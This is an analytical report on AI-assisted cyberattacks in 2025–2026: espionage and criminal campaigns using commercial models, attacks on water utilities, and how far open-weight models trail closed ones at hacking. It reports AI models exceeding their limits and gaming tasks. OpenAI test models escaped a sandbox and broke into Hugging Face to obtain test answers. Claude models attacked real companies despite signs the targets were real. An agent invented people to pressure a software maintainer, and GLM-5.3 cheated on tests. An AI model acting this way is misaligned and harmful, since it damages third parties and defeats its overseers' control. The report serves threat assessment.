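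Two espionage operations in Anthropic's 2026 report are useful for comparison. The company links one of them to Russian state intelligence. That operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it.

The other was a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and got into at least three. Its agents found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the campaign to two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students. Some of the material the group collected matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not say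 that the government directed the group.

Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication, because criminals, activists and states can all delegate the skilled work to a model. The cases support this better for the amount of work than for its difficulty, since most of the attacks relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and other familiar weaknesses. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

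The cyberattacks in that report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the company sells more widely. None used its strongest models. The attacks are therefore evidence of what attackers could do with generally available models up to August 2026, not with the best models.

### What most banned users did

Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

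Of these 832 users, 574 (69%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, a stage where an agent has to adapt to what it finds. These 54 users had the highest average risk score.

That may be changing. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The rating combines how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact, so a higher rating does not mean an attack succeeded.

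### Break-ins during tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company shut the intruder out two days after it got in.

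Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had carried out the break-in. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. The models escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

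OpenAI's own defences also failed. The agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's internal systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity itself, but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the models had broken out again until Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed something odd but did not recognise it as an attack on another company.

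The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found after realising that its first search had missed some records. In all four, a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was not.

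Meta and Google had similar accidents. A Meta model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. It changed that company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, which cites The Information. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May (Willison, 2026).

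The same contractor, Irregular, ran or hosted the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and OpenAI reported a separate incident in one of its environments. Some of the GPT-6 Astra test results described above also come from Irregular. Irregular said the accidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That description does not fit the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

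AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

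### Weak targets and missing attackers

The accidents are better evidence about ordinary companies' defences than most tests, because nobody had prepared the targets. Claude got into the first three organisations mainly through weak passwords and other basic security flaws. Anthropic managed to reach two of them before its July announcement, and neither had noticed the break-in. One victim was a security company whose automatic scanner ran a malicious program that Mythos 5 had put in a public software library. The model then used the scanner's credentials to get into the company's systems.

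In another of these incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one. Criminals who will rob anyone can accept thousands of failures, because each one takes an agent very little effort, but a group that wants to attack one particular utility cannot simply move on to the next target.

Hugging Face was a stronger target. It noticed the intruder and removed it within two days, but only after the agents had taken code and credentials. This is the best-documented case, because both Hugging Face and the company that ran the agents investigated it. It shows that agents can get through a real technology company's defences without a person choosing each step.

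The accidents do not show what hostile users can do, because the models ran without the usual safeguards, some were not on sale, and AI companies paid for the computing. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied closely. A criminal or terrorist would first have to get past such filters or use another model.

These agents, however, reached real companies through a mistake or in search of a shortcut. A hostile user would have told them to attack real companies, chosen the targets and tried to hide, so the same models might have done more damage under a determined attacker. The accidents also don't give a success rate, because in almost all of the 141,006 test runs covered by Anthropic's first search, the models were not trying to enter a real company.

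The models' behaviour in these incidents shows that a model's own caution is not a reliable barrier to misuse. Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

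### Which cases become public

AI developers see only what happens on their own services. Anthropic acknowledged this in its reports of August and November 2025, which said that its findings concerned Claude but probably reflected how people use other companies' models. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer has a record of the attack. Investigators then have to determine from the traces on the victim's network whether an agent was involved.

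Those traces may show that an agent was involved without showing which one. Hugging Face had a detailed log of its intruder's actions but still could not identify the model. The company suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions were wrong. Attackers also hide deliberately. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys (codes that give software access to a paid service) for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

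Failed attacks are even less likely to become public. Attackers have no reason to announce them, and a company that blocks an intrusion seldom learns whether AI was involved. Google's account of the exploit that probably failed is a rare exception. Even successful break-ins can go unnoticed, as Anthropic's accidents showed.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. They prefer striking ones, and they may benefit if people think their models are powerful or buy them for defence. But reports of misuse are embarrassing and can invite regulation. Because of all these biases, the public record probably contains too few cases, and those cases are probably more successful and more automated than average.

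The table lists the eight deliberate operations described here in which attackers who used AI are known or believed to have broken into real organisations. It leaves out the testing accidents and the exploit that Google thinks failed.

| Operation | Attacker | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | At least 17 | Number not published |
| Espionage, 2025 | Chinese state group | About 30 | "A handful" |
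| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Criminals | Not published | Several companies, and data from thousands of their customers |
| Attacks on booking and AI companies, 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | More than 30 | At least 2 |
| Attacks on political organisations, 2026 | One activist | 42 | At least 14 |
| Credential theft, 2026 | Suspected criminal | Not published | At least 1 |
| Espionage, 2026 | Russian state group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
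| Espionage, 2026 | Chinese-speaking group, sponsor unclear | About 50 | At least 3 |

Non-state attackers were apparently responsible for five of the eight cases. States were responsible for two, and the sponsor of the other is unclear. The cases are too few and too unevenly reported to estimate the non-state share of all AI-assisted attacks, but they do show that such attacks are not limited to governments.

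None of the eight operations involved a known terrorist organisation. This is weak evidence that terrorists are not trying, because an AI developer might not recognise terrorists using its model and could not see them using an open-weight one. The attackers wanted money in four of the five non-state operations and wanted to expose political opponents in the fifth. None of these attackers is known to have interrupted a physical service.

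## AI-assisted attacks on water and power utilities

In the summer of 2026, attackers locked operators out of water systems across the United States. Nobody has published good evidence that AI played a part in those attacks. Within weeks, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write attack tools for industrial equipment, and some news reports treated the warning and the attacks as one story. Investigators have documented one AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility in detail, but that attacker apparently never reached the control system.

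### Lock-outs at US waterworks

In late July 2026, operators at water systems in Minnesota could no longer log in or manage their equipment remotely. State officials said the attackers had targeted more than 30 systems there (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions. CISA later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. In December, NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) put the number of compromised facilities in the hundreds. These counts don't all measure the same thing, since attackers can target a utility without getting in, but the rise probably also reflects victims that were identified later.

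The attackers changed passwords on internet-connected controllers, locking staff out. Some utilities switched to manual operation, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Braham, Minnesota, was among the towns that turned to a backup supply or told residents to boil their water. Water pressure changed in a few places. Low pressure can let contaminated water seep into pipes, so a utility may issue a boil-water notice before it knows whether the water is contaminated. NPR found no evidence that the attacks made the water dangerous.

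A second wave followed soon after the first but attracted no attention at the time. Dragos, an industrial security company, reconstructed it after an entity calling itself the American Reckoning released material about the attacks, which Dragos judged to be genuine. In this wave, the attackers used new malware, which Dragos named TURNTAG, against a different type of industrial machine. They quietly changed the machines' settings rather than simply locking operators out. Across both waves, they hit thousands of devices in the water, oil and gas, and manufacturing sectors in more than two dozen countries.

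Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that the attackers had tried to switch off alarms and strain the machines, but knew little about the processes the machines controlled. On Assante and Lee's scale, this is closer to simple disruption than to planned manipulation of a process. But attackers can still cause an accident by changing a setting they do not understand. A changed setting is also harder to notice than a lock-out, because the operator has to know the previous value.

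The longest reported stoppage, and one of the most worrying of these cases, was in Britain. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant, which then shut down for four days. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. But the British case is one of the worst documented, and Mueller said that key details were unknown, including the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached.

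### The grounds for suspecting Iran

The attacks came during the Iran war, and NPR reports that most experts consider Iran the most likely culprit. Federal agencies had warned in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several manufacturers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacked exposed water controllers in 2023.

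The evidence that Iran was behind the Minnesota attacks is circumstantial. A memo sent to the water industry at the end of July mentioned Iran but offered no direct evidence of its involvement, according to *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early December the US government had still not publicly accused anyone. Some analysts have been less cautious. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) calls the attacks Iranian and describes them as months in the making.

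Dragos has not linked the group behind the second wave, which it calls STRUVITE, to any state. It found some technical overlap between STRUVITE and CyberAv3ngers but no clear connection. The American Reckoning's activist image does not rule out state backing, because CyberAv3ngers and the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn also presented themselves as activists.

Iranian involvement is likely in the first wave but uncertain in the second. If an independent group carried out the second wave, that wave would be the most widespread non-state attack on industrial equipment so far.

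### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts that could break into a widely used family of Siemens controllers while posing as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts relied on public information, known vulnerabilities and poor protection. The targets included factories, energy companies, waterworks, chemical and food producers, and commercial buildings.

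The agencies did not name the attackers or report any damage. They thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and improving their tools to prepare for later disruption. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools.

Five agencies with access to intelligence are a good source for the claim that the attacks were happening, but their statement about AI is harder to assess. They did not explain how they knew that a model had written the scripts, which model it was, or how much a person had corrected. The word "dramatically" is also their judgement, because they did not compare the attackers' progress with what the same people could have done without AI.

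A lack of practice equipment has limited outside groups. However, the agencies describe attackers testing and refining their methods on particular models of controller at installations in the United States. An attacker who can reach many exposed devices may not need to buy one to practice on, though testing on other people's plants increases the chance of being discovered or of breaking something too early.

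### One campaign or two?

The August warning and the July attacks both concern internet-connected controllers in the United States, and Siemens was among the manufacturers in the July alert about Iran-affiliated hackers. Greig thought the August warning appeared to show the water campaign extending to other industries. Sabin reports that the device in the August warning had played a key role in the attacks on water systems.

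But the agencies did not say that the July attackers were also behind the Siemens activity, which they presented as one part of a wider threat. They described preparation for an attack, whereas the July attackers had already locked operators out. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* wrongly states that the agencies blamed Iranian hackers.

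The public evidence doesn't establish whether the same attackers did both. They could have, perhaps using AI to prepare for the next round while the first was under way, but different groups could equally have noticed the same poorly protected equipment. The August warning therefore isn't proof that AI helped to disrupt water systems in July, nor does the suspicion of Iran in July establish who wrote the scripts.

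### Malware that a model may have written

A more direct claim about AI appeared in December. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) attributes that assessment to Dragos, but it relies on a Startup Fortune article and does not name the malware or the utility.

The third-hand report appeared on the same day as NPR's account of TURNTAG, so it may concern the same malware. The word "simple" fits, because Dragos called TURNTAG unsophisticated. The other details fit less well, because NPR does not mention AI writing TURNTAG and reports that Dragos had not tied the group to a state. Dragos may have discussed AI elsewhere, or the claim may have changed as one outlet summarised another. AI could have written TURNTAG, but a third-hand report is weak evidence that it did.

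The malware ZionSiphon was meant to disrupt Israeli desalination plants, partly by raising chlorine to unsafe levels. The security company Darktrace described it in April 2026, and alarming news reports followed. Dragos' assessment, *ZionSiphon*, calls it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. The malware looks for files and programs that do not exist at real plants and that a model probably guessed. Darktrace had identified an error that stopped it from running, but Dragos found that it would still fail if that error were corrected.

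Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* similarly finds that the malware's logic does not match how water and desalination plants operate. The malware tries to infer what a stored number means from its size, but the same number can mean different things at different plants.

ZionSiphon shows that a model asked for a finished weapon can invent plausible details when its user has no access to the target. A user who doesn't know the subject can't spot them. Dragos thought a working version would take months of research and probably an intrusion into the chosen plant to collect information. The agents in PLCBench did much better, but they had a description of the process and could see how it responded to each change. Knowledge of the particular plant still seems to be a barrier, even if general knowledge of industrial equipment is becoming easier to get.

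A better model might avoid some of the mistakes in ZionSiphon, or at least flag which details were guesses. But without a plant's documents, it could only guess at the plant's layout.

### The intrusion in Monterrey

The best evidence of AI use against a utility comes from Monterrey, in northern Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Mexican public bodies, including the tax authority and the electoral institute. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker targeted nine government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records on citizens. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area.

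The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine those from the utility. Dragos studied more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts generated by AI. This evidence is far better than that in the American cases, because the investigators could see what the models had produced and how the attacker used it.

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude wrote and improved the tools. The main one was a 17,000-line program, assembled from well-known techniques and revised whenever something failed. A second tool, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish.

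Claude came across a server that passed information between the office and the industrial equipment. Nobody had told it to look for operational technology, and the attacker had shown no real knowledge of it, but Claude identified the server's purpose and classed it as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a large number of likely passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had got into the control system.

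A person started the operation, chose the victims and gave Claude its tasks, and the water utility's control system apparently remained out of reach, so this was not a case of a model hacking a control system by itself. However, Claude identified the plant as a target and looked for a way in on its own initiative. This still matters because a thief looking only for data may overlook such a server, but an agent can point out its value and begin an attack within hours.

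The failure is only modestly reassuring. The utility was protected at that point because the attacker could not guess a password, and an attacker might have got into a plant with a factory-set password. The attacker's models were also much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026. Both Astra models developed and tested their own ideas about weaknesses on Zero Energy, so a newer agent might have looked for another way in when the passwords failed.

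Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied and carried out thousands of commands in the operation, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

Dragos's main conclusion is that the models had given the attacker no new industrial capability and that nobody it tracks was using AI to disrupt plants autonomously. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and its report recommends that utilities have such monitoring. The main conclusion is more credible than that recommendation because it does less to help Dragos's business.

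### Less time and expertise, the same ways in

Several experts who spoke to Sabin in August 2026 thought AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses in utilities, but not fundamentally changing how they break in. Mueller said attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or work through its manuals before they could target it.

The Monterrey evidence supports both parts of this view. Claude used familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, and Dragos estimated that it cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. The American cases support the part about how attackers get in, since the attackers targeted exposed and poorly protected devices. These cases provide much less evidence about time and expertise, because nobody has published a record of how the July attackers worked.

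Even if AI-assisted attackers use the same ways into utilities as before, they may attack more of them. Many small utilities have probably avoided attack because nobody thought them worth a skilled person's time. If an agent can study an unfamiliar controller in an afternoon, attackers have less reason to leave these utilities alone. The ways in may also change. AI-assisted attackers have already exploited previously unknown flaws in ordinary business software, and attackers may have used old weaknesses on utilities only because those were enough.

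Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, went further than the others. He told Greig that time had replaced expertise as the barrier, and that after the preparation described in the August warning, the second half of an attack "is cheap". That may be true of locking out operators or changing settings at random, but it is doubtful for planned physical damage. The agents in PLCBench often changed the right value without lasting effect, and the people who wrote ZionSiphon and TURNTAG seem to have known little about the processes they were attacking. Frenos sells security services, as do the companies of most of the experts in these reports.

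### The same attacks without AI

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Effect on the plant | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water systems, first wave, July 2026 | None published | Lock-outs, manual operation, boil-water notices | Probably linked to Iran |
| TURNTAG, second wave, July 2026 | Third-hand report that may concern other malware | Changed settings on industrial machines | Unclear |
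| British power plant, summer 2026 | None published | Four-day shutdown, according to one newspaper | Reportedly Iran-backed |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Statement by five US agencies | None reported | Unidentified |
| ZionSiphon, 2026 | Dragos' analysis of the code | None, because it does not work | Unidentified |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | More than 350 recovered files | None found | Unknown, probably not a foreign government |

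The lock-outs would probably have been possible without AI, as the 2023 attacks by CyberAv3ngers were. Repeating similar attacks at a hundred sites takes organisation more than new skill. AI might have helped the attackers work faster or cover more types of equipment, but nothing published shows that it did. TURNTAG probably didn't require AI either, since a competent programmer could presumably have written it. Pearson's explanation of the attacks does not depend on AI: "Disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on exposure, not skill."

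How much AI helped with the Siemens scripts depends on who the attackers were. It would have saved some time for a government with its own industrial engineers, while people who could not program might never have produced a working tool without it. The agencies' description fits either group, so this case is weak evidence that AI has given beginners an ability they lacked.

AI made the clearest difference in Monterrey. A skilled hacker could have stolen the same data without it, though probably more slowly or from fewer victims. But this attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment and might well have ignored the server that Claude singled out. Without AI, there might have been no attempt on the control system, though the result for the water supply would have been the same.

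ZionSiphon might not have been written without AI if its author could not write code for industrial equipment. AI seems to have raised the author's ambition more than their ability. Failures like this still take up defenders' time, and Dragos complained about the attention ZionSiphon received.

### Whether any attacker was independent

The Monterrey attack is also the best candidate for one by a group with no state behind it. Gambit's researchers did not believe the attacker had ties to a foreign government, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it already tracked. Neither finding rules out state backing, since the attacker's identity is unknown and a government could hire someone new. Even so, an attacker with no evident industrial knowledge used two commercial AI services to get as far as the login page of a system connected to a city's water controls.

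The July attacks are relevant to the risk from independent groups even if Iran ordered them. Iran may have supplied the motive, the organisation and protection from arrest, but changing passwords on exposed controllers does not require a state's laboratories or engineers. A hacktivist group that wanted to do the same could probably have done so at some of the same utilities, with or without AI. No such group is clearly known to have done this on the same scale, which suggests that these groups were held back by a lack of motive or organisation, or by fear of arrest, as well as by a lack of skill.

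## Who can get capable models, and how soon

The attacker in Monterrey used AI services that anyone could pay for, and none of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's strongest models. Results such as the Astra models' performance on Zero Energy are therefore poor evidence of what a criminal or terrorist group can do today. They become relevant when such a group can use an equally capable model.

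The group would have to get that model from someone else. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), leading models are too expensive for most governments to train, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced ones. A group can open an account with a commercial service and try to get past its restrictions, steal someone else's access, or download an open-weight model.

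The essay *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that criminals gain more from a good model they can run privately than from a better one they can't get. Most criminal operations don't depend on a single difficult task, so an agent that helps a little with many tasks could make a large difference.

That seems right for thieves, but some violent groups already use closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, uses mostly closed AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. Semafor does not mention cyberattacks, but the report is evidence that restrictions on closed models do not completely prevent terrorists from using them.

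### How far open-weight models trail

The lead time is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it appears in a closed one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lead time for hacking at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short exercises. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates.

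The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In AISI's hacking tests, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both Chinese models matched the same older models when AISI used 96 exercises and allowed 20 times as many tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which used separate tests, also found that model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

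On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. Short exercises hardly test long planning, so a weakness in planning would explain why the gap was wider on this range than on the exercises. But AISI has far fewer ranges than exercises and treats the range results as weaker evidence.

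DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same network, although Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the best model even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on that network. The 4-to-7-month figure describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general, but an attacker needs only the best one.

The method also measures the gap when it is smallest, on the day an open-weight model comes out. The gap then grows with every new closed model until the next open-weight release. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

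### What a run costs

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model. AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On exercises that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

A group could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. This would help a criminal who wants to try attacking many weakly protected companies. It would help much less against one well-defended target, because all 70 runs could stall at the same step.

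These are prices for using the model on its developer's computers, where the developer could monitor what users do. A group that wants privacy has to run the model itself, and the best open-weight models are large. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even if each parameter were compressed to half a byte, the model would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is similar in size.

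Anyone can download a model like Kimi K3, but not everyone can run it. A criminal group with ransom income could rent suitable servers, though the rental company would have a record of the customer. A supporter who can send Islamic State €200 could not buy such servers. Smaller models are easier to run. GLM-5.3, which followed GLM-5.2 in August, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It would need about a ninth as much memory as Kimi K3.

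### A worked example

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If AISI's estimate of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of similar ability should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. AISI had warned that its estimate might not apply to the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring, so this is a fair test of the estimate.

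Kimi K3 came close by the start of that period. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished the attack once in ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and finished three times. Chance could explain the difference in finished attacks. The difference in exploiting flaws was much clearer, because Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 never did.

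GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap. Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the model on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI 'GLM-5.3' has more than twice its predecessor's ability with attack code") reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits.

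Outside testers disagree about how far GLM-5.3 is behind the best closed models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) liken it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. That would put it a little under five months behind. But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, which would put it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's figure is probably the safer one to use, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about open release.

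The choice of test also matters for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reports 84.5%, slightly more than the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That test alone would suggest there is no gap between them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed in some multistage attacks but also break its instructions, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts.

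The best evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses three new cyber ranges to compare it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. One range, Doing Life, is a small company network with basic protection. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that every machine has anti-virus software and that the builders switched off weaker login methods.

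Kimi K3.1 Pro took over this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither could finish Zero Energy. With so few successes, the two models could differ quite a lot in true ability, so the results support no stronger description than AISI's "comparably". Again, nobody was defending the networks.

Mythos 5 succeeds Mythos Preview and is presumably at least as capable. If so, an open-weight model had reached April's level on simulated networks by November, about seven months later. By this measure, the lag is within the estimated range, though near its upper end. AISI also concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

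Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If the seven failures on Doing Life cost about as much each as the successes, the total there was around $140 per network successfully attacked, which is still far less than a day of a skilled hacker's time would cost.

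AISI reported on 1 December that both Astra models had solved Zero Energy. The same lag of four to seven months would mean open-weight models can solve it between April and July 2027. The NCSC also expects the capabilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Martin. These dates matter mainly for well-protected companies, because a group can already use much older models to attack a waterworks that uses a factory-set password.

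### Why the gap may widen or close

Few companies can train an open-weight model near the frontier, so the lead time depends heavily on what two or three Chinese companies decide to publish. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing their best models, the lead time would start to grow immediately.

Some developers appear to be growing more cautious. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI then found that the reduced model matched Mythos 5 on the ranges. Either the reduction was small or the model would have done even better without it, and nobody outside Moonshot can easily tell which.

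A shortage of computing power could also hold open-weight developers back. In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026), Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, says that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a leading model needs. US export rules restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, but an American official has alleged that Moonshot had access to some of the restricted ones.

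The same official accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was better at general work than at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a distilled model would have few good examples of hacking to copy. If this theory is right, the controls on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open-weight models, and keeping the strongest models off general sale slows it further.

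The theory is plausible for Kimi K3 but does not fit GLM-5.2 well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it was less far behind in hacking than in general ability. GLM-5.3 also practiced in controlled environments, which lets a model improve without copying another, and a program can check automatically whether an exploit works. If other developers train their models the same way, the gap could close even if the filters on closed models worked perfectly.

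The gap between closed and open-weight models could widen because closed models are still improving quickly. Closed models exploited every flaw in ExploitBench within five months of first finishing The Last Ones. Open-weight developers have to match each advance, and their success in 2026 does not guarantee that they will succeed in 2027.

### Controls on closed models

The developer of a closed model can choose its customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could find flaws before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration lets the developer check who is asking and makes misuse easier to trace.

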